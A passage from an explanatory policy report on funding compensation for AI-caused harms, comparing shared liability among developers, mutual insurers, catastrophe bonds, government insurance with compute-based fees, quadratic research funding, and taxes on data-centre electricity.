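Risk scores also give the rivals a reason to check each other's scores. If B shows that A's score should have been 60, the scores add up to 120 and B's bill falls from $12 billion to $10 billion. With equal shares, B would gain nothing from correcting A's score. The same incentive could lead B to exaggerate A's faults, so an independent body would have to set the scores.

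A developer could also reduce its bill by becoming safer, provided its score reflected the improvement. If A cut its score from 40 to 20, its share would fall from $16 billion to $10 billion. But Friedman suggests estimating risk from computing power, model size and AI revenue. These measure a developer's size, and A could not reduce any of them by improving its safeguards. A useful score would have to include evidence about safety, such as independent test results.

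### Problems with shared liability

Friedman's scheme need not make E more reckless. If the rivals pay only after E has spent all of its $20 billion, E loses as much in a disaster as it would under ordinary liability. Friedman also considers requiring the rivals to pay earlier, because bankruptcy might destroy a company that was close to an important safety discovery or send its technology to less careful owners. If E's payment stopped at $10 billion, it would have half as much to lose, and each rival's equal share would rise to $12.5 billion. Friedman suggests making E repay the rivals over time, which would restore some of its incentive to be careful.

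After the accident, the rivals would have a reason to help E hide from its victims the mistakes they previously had a reason to expose. If E's lawyers persuaded the court to reduce the damages from $60 billion to $40 billion, each rival would save $5 billion under equal shares. Judges would therefore need access to any inspection reports the rivals had written.

Shared liability could also bankrupt a careful company. If D had only $6 billion, its equal share, $10 billion, would ruin it and leave the others to pay another $4 billion. Erdélyi and Erdélyi warn that collecting money after a crisis can add to contributors' financial problems. An annual limit on payments, like the one for nuclear operators, would help the companies survive, but victims would wait longer for their money.

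A start-up might hesitate to enter a market where a competitor's accident could leave it owing $8 billion, an equal share if five firms survived. Exempting small companies would remove this barrier but would let a small company with a dangerous model avoid contributing. Setting contributions by risk score is a better solution if the scores are accurate.

Friedman would let companies agree on safety practices and outside audits. He thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under competition law, but proposes an exemption to remove any doubt. A broad exemption could allow established developers to demand audits that newcomers could not afford. Requiring a regulator to approve each agreement would reduce this risk.

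AI developers may also find it harder than nuclear companies to monitor one another. A power company loses little by letting engineers from a utility in another state inspect its reactor, but an AI developer that allowed similar inspections might reveal its most valuable research. Independent inspectors could keep that research secret, but rivals would then have to trust the inspectors' conclusions.

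### An insurer that the developers own

Developers could instead pool money before an accident. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, suggest a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by the companies it covers. Each developer would pay premiums, and the mutual would pay claims against any member up to a limit. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers American reactor owners' own losses, already works this way.

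Suppose the five developers in the earlier example had built up $15 billion in a mutual. After E's disaster, victims could collect $15 billion from the mutual and $20 billion from E. If Friedman's scheme also applied, E's four rivals would owe a total of $25 billion instead of $40 billion, or $6.25 billion each.

A mutual could employ its own inspectors, charge careless members more and fund safety research that each developer would otherwise leave to its competitors. But the inspectors would work for the companies they inspected. The members might also agree to overlook one another's shortcuts, or deny cover to a newcomer, which would keep it out of the market if the law required insurance.

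A mutual with only five members can't spread losses as widely as a car insurer with millions of customers. Trout and colleagues would therefore add other sources of money, including catastrophe bonds. Investors who buy these bonds earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. They provide the money in advance, which makes it available immediately but also makes the cover expensive. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

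The government would cover losses above a certain level. Trout and colleagues argue that it would probably have to help after a disaster anyway, so it should set conditions beforehand, such as security requirements. They also want to avoid a repeat of the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks, when insurers stopped covering terrorism and some airlines and construction projects could not operate without cover. Congress responded with a public guarantee for terrorism insurance, which Trout and colleagues call a pure subsidy, citing evidence that it created moral hazard.

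*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* raises a more basic objection to public guarantees. Governments can justify sharing the risks of vaccines because vaccination benefits everyone, but it is less clear why taxpayers should insure private AI companies. Charging developers for the guarantee would partly answer the objection if the charge reflected the risk.

### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can reduce harm by making a developer take account of damage it could not pay for. Suppose developer E has $20 billion and a 1% yearly chance of causing $60 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $250 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $300 million of expected harm a year. Without insurance, E would not take it, because E can lose at most its $20 billion and so would save only $100 million a year.

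If E had to insure the full $60 billion and its premium matched its risk, taking the precaution would cut the premium from $600 million to $300 million, so E would take it. If the insurer charged $600 million whatever E did, E would save nothing by taking the precaution and would have less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

The amount of cover matters too. If E had only $10 billion of insurance, priced according to risk, E and the insurer could pay $30 billion between them. The precaution would save E $50 million in premiums and $100 million in its own expected losses. The total, $150 million, is still less than $250 million.

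Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers can inspect companies, set safety rules, fund research and refuse cover. But they sometimes charge too little to win customers, or encourage companies to hide damaging information.

Trout thinks insurance has more potential to improve safety when a rare disaster would hurt outsiders than when a faulty product would hurt customers, because customers can already punish the seller by buying elsewhere. Frontier AI therefore looks like a promising area for insurance, since developers are racing one another and may underestimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

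He recommends a narrow legal requirement for a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, would cover them. A developer could not meet the requirement by creating an insurer that covered only itself. He thinks a broader requirement that let developers buy cheap, limited cover would be worse. Having only one insurer would prevent competitors from offering weaker safety rules to attract developers, but a developer that the insurer treated unfairly would have nowhere else to go.

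This argument is theoretical and draws on experience in other industries. Nobody has yet measured whether insurance makes frontier developers safer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research.

Insurers are not yet ready for this role. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately. But in another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for overseeing AI agents. Many existing policies may cover AI losses without mentioning them, so insurers have not charged for the risk. Some insurers have begun to exclude it.

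Past claims are also a poor guide when the technology changes so quickly. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test models directly and share information about incidents. They think insurers could provide billions of dollars of cover for businesses that use AI agents by 2030, but only if they cooperate with each other. Many of the report's authors work for insurers or brokers, which would benefit from a larger market.

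Even a well-organised industry could not cover every risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reduces the traditional tests of whether a risk is insurable to six. Among other things, losses must happen by chance, the premium must be acceptable to both sides, and the largest possible loss must have a limit. A disaster that could do trillions of dollars of damage fails the test of limited loss, however carefully an insurer inspects the developer.

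### Charging for uninsurable risk in advance

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against such disasters and charge them before any harm happens. A developer would pay a fee for each training run above a threshold of computing power, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the fee would not depend on a near miss.

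The government would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. It would then survey experts, probably once a year, about how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power would be to cause each one. If a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm and the experts put its probability at 1 in 10,000, the developer would pay $100 million for that risk.

Experts may not answer carefully or honestly, so Trout would pay them according to a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. Suppose the survey asks whether the risk is above 1 in 10,000, and everyone predicts that 25% of experts will say yes. If 40% say yes, those experts earn a reward, because their answer was 1.6 times as common as predicted. The experts who said no do worse, because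 60% gave that answer when everyone had predicted 75%.

The method encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will usually expect that view to be more common than experts predict on average. Her best chance of a reward is therefore to give her true opinion, as long as she expects most other experts to be honest too.

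Trout wants developers to take part because they know things that outsiders don't. But they have a reason to understate the risk, since their fees depend on it. He suggests offering very large rewards for honesty, or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. But a developer whose answers affected only competitors' fees would have a reason to exaggerate the risk. Trout expects this to discourage developers from colluding to understate it, but exaggeration would distort the results too. His stronger safeguards are making sure most respondents are independent experts, fining developers that collude, and rewarding people who report them.

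The survey rewards experts for giving their real opinions, but those opinions can still be wrong, and it may be decades before anyone can compare them with what happened. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

Trout also recommends making the fee depend on computing power, which could repeat a mistake he finds in nuclear regulation. The government used to charge reactor owners for its guarantee according to their plants' maximum power. He points out that this gave owners no reason to take more care after choosing a plant's size. Like a tax on large models, the fee would not reward careful testing. To avoid this, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards.

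### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would spend much of the revenue on safety research. A discovery by one developer can help all of them, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Under a method called quadratic financing, developers choose which projects to support and the government adds money according to this formula:

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²

where c₁ is the first developer's contribution, c₂ is the second's, and so on. If four developers each give $1 million to a project, its total funding is $16 million, so the government adds $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that several companies find useful.

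It also rewards fraud. A developer with $4 million could pretend to be four separate contributors and collect the extra $12 million. Two developers could also agree to support each other's projects, even if neither thought the other's research was useful. The government would have to check who was contributing and why.

Fees spent on research would not be available to compensate victims. If the country survived a disaster, the government would have to find money for compensation elsewhere. Trout accepts that neither a developer nor a government could pay for human extinction, so a fee for that risk can only help prevent it.

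### Taxing the harm that AI does to others

A tax on AI's external costs would also apply without an identified victim. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that such taxes can discourage harmful activity, help people who bear its costs and pay for government oversight.

The case for a tax is strongest when officials can measure the activity that causes the harm. Data centres use large amounts of electricity, which can raise bills for nearby residents and force utilities to build new infrastructure. Utilities already record how much electricity each centre uses. A tax on that electricity would encourage developers to use less, and the revenue could pay for improvements to the grid. Virginia has approved a tax on data centres' electricity use.

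The same tax would be a poor way to reduce catastrophic risk. Like a fee based on computing power, it would not reward a developer for protecting its model against misuse. A developer that trained an equally dangerous model with half the electricity would pay half as much. Faivre and Cen acknowledge that estimates of catastrophic risk are speculative and that a tax on the wrong activity can discourage useful work without preventing harm.

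One proposal would tax a model's training or development, rather than its later use, when releasing it could do irreversible harm. The developer would pay before the model spread, but the government would still have to estimate the risk. For cyberattacks, it would have to predict which of the model's abilities criminals would exploit.

Raising money for oversight doesn't require such precise estimates. For fiscal 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, the tax would raise $20 million a year from two developers that each used one billion kilowatt-hours annually. The tax could also become law more easily than other rules, because the Senate can pass some tax measures with a simple majority. But the law would have to reserve the revenue for oversight, or legislators could spend it on something else, as states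 did with tobacco money.

Developers could pass the tax on to customers or move their data centres abroad. Higher prices would reduce demand for the taxed service, which may be what legislators want, but moving abroad would shift the harm without reducing it. A tax could also slow useful innovation. Faivre and Cen therefore see taxes as a supplement to other rules, and as unsuitable for some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

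Some current proposals are mainly meant to share the profits from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. The tax could raise a lot of money, but a company could not reduce its bill by making its models safer.

### Which schemes need an identified victim

Some of these schemes collect money from developers only after someone proves a loss, while others collect it because of a public cost, a risk or a taxed activity.

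| Scheme | Identified victim? | What someone must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | Yes | A nuclear accident caused the loss |
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi's fund | Yes, for payments out | An AI failure caused the loss, even if nobody could foresee it |
| Frazier's superfund | No | AI contributed to the state's costs |
| Shared residual liability | Yes | A developer is liable and can't pay in full |
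| Industry mutual | Yes, for payments out | The policy covers a member's liability |
| Trout's state insurer | No, for the fee | The probability and cost of a disaster |
| Externality tax | No | How much of the taxed activity took place |

The distinction matters most for small losses. Someone who loses $300 to an AI-assisted scam is no more likely to sue if a mutual or a group of rival developers can pay the damages. The compensation fund might help if claiming were easy, but Erdélyi and Erdélyi report a widespread view that guarantee schemes should cover only substantial losses. Frazier's superfund could charge developers for what the state spends fighting such fraud without any victim having to come forward, but it would not repay the victims' losses.
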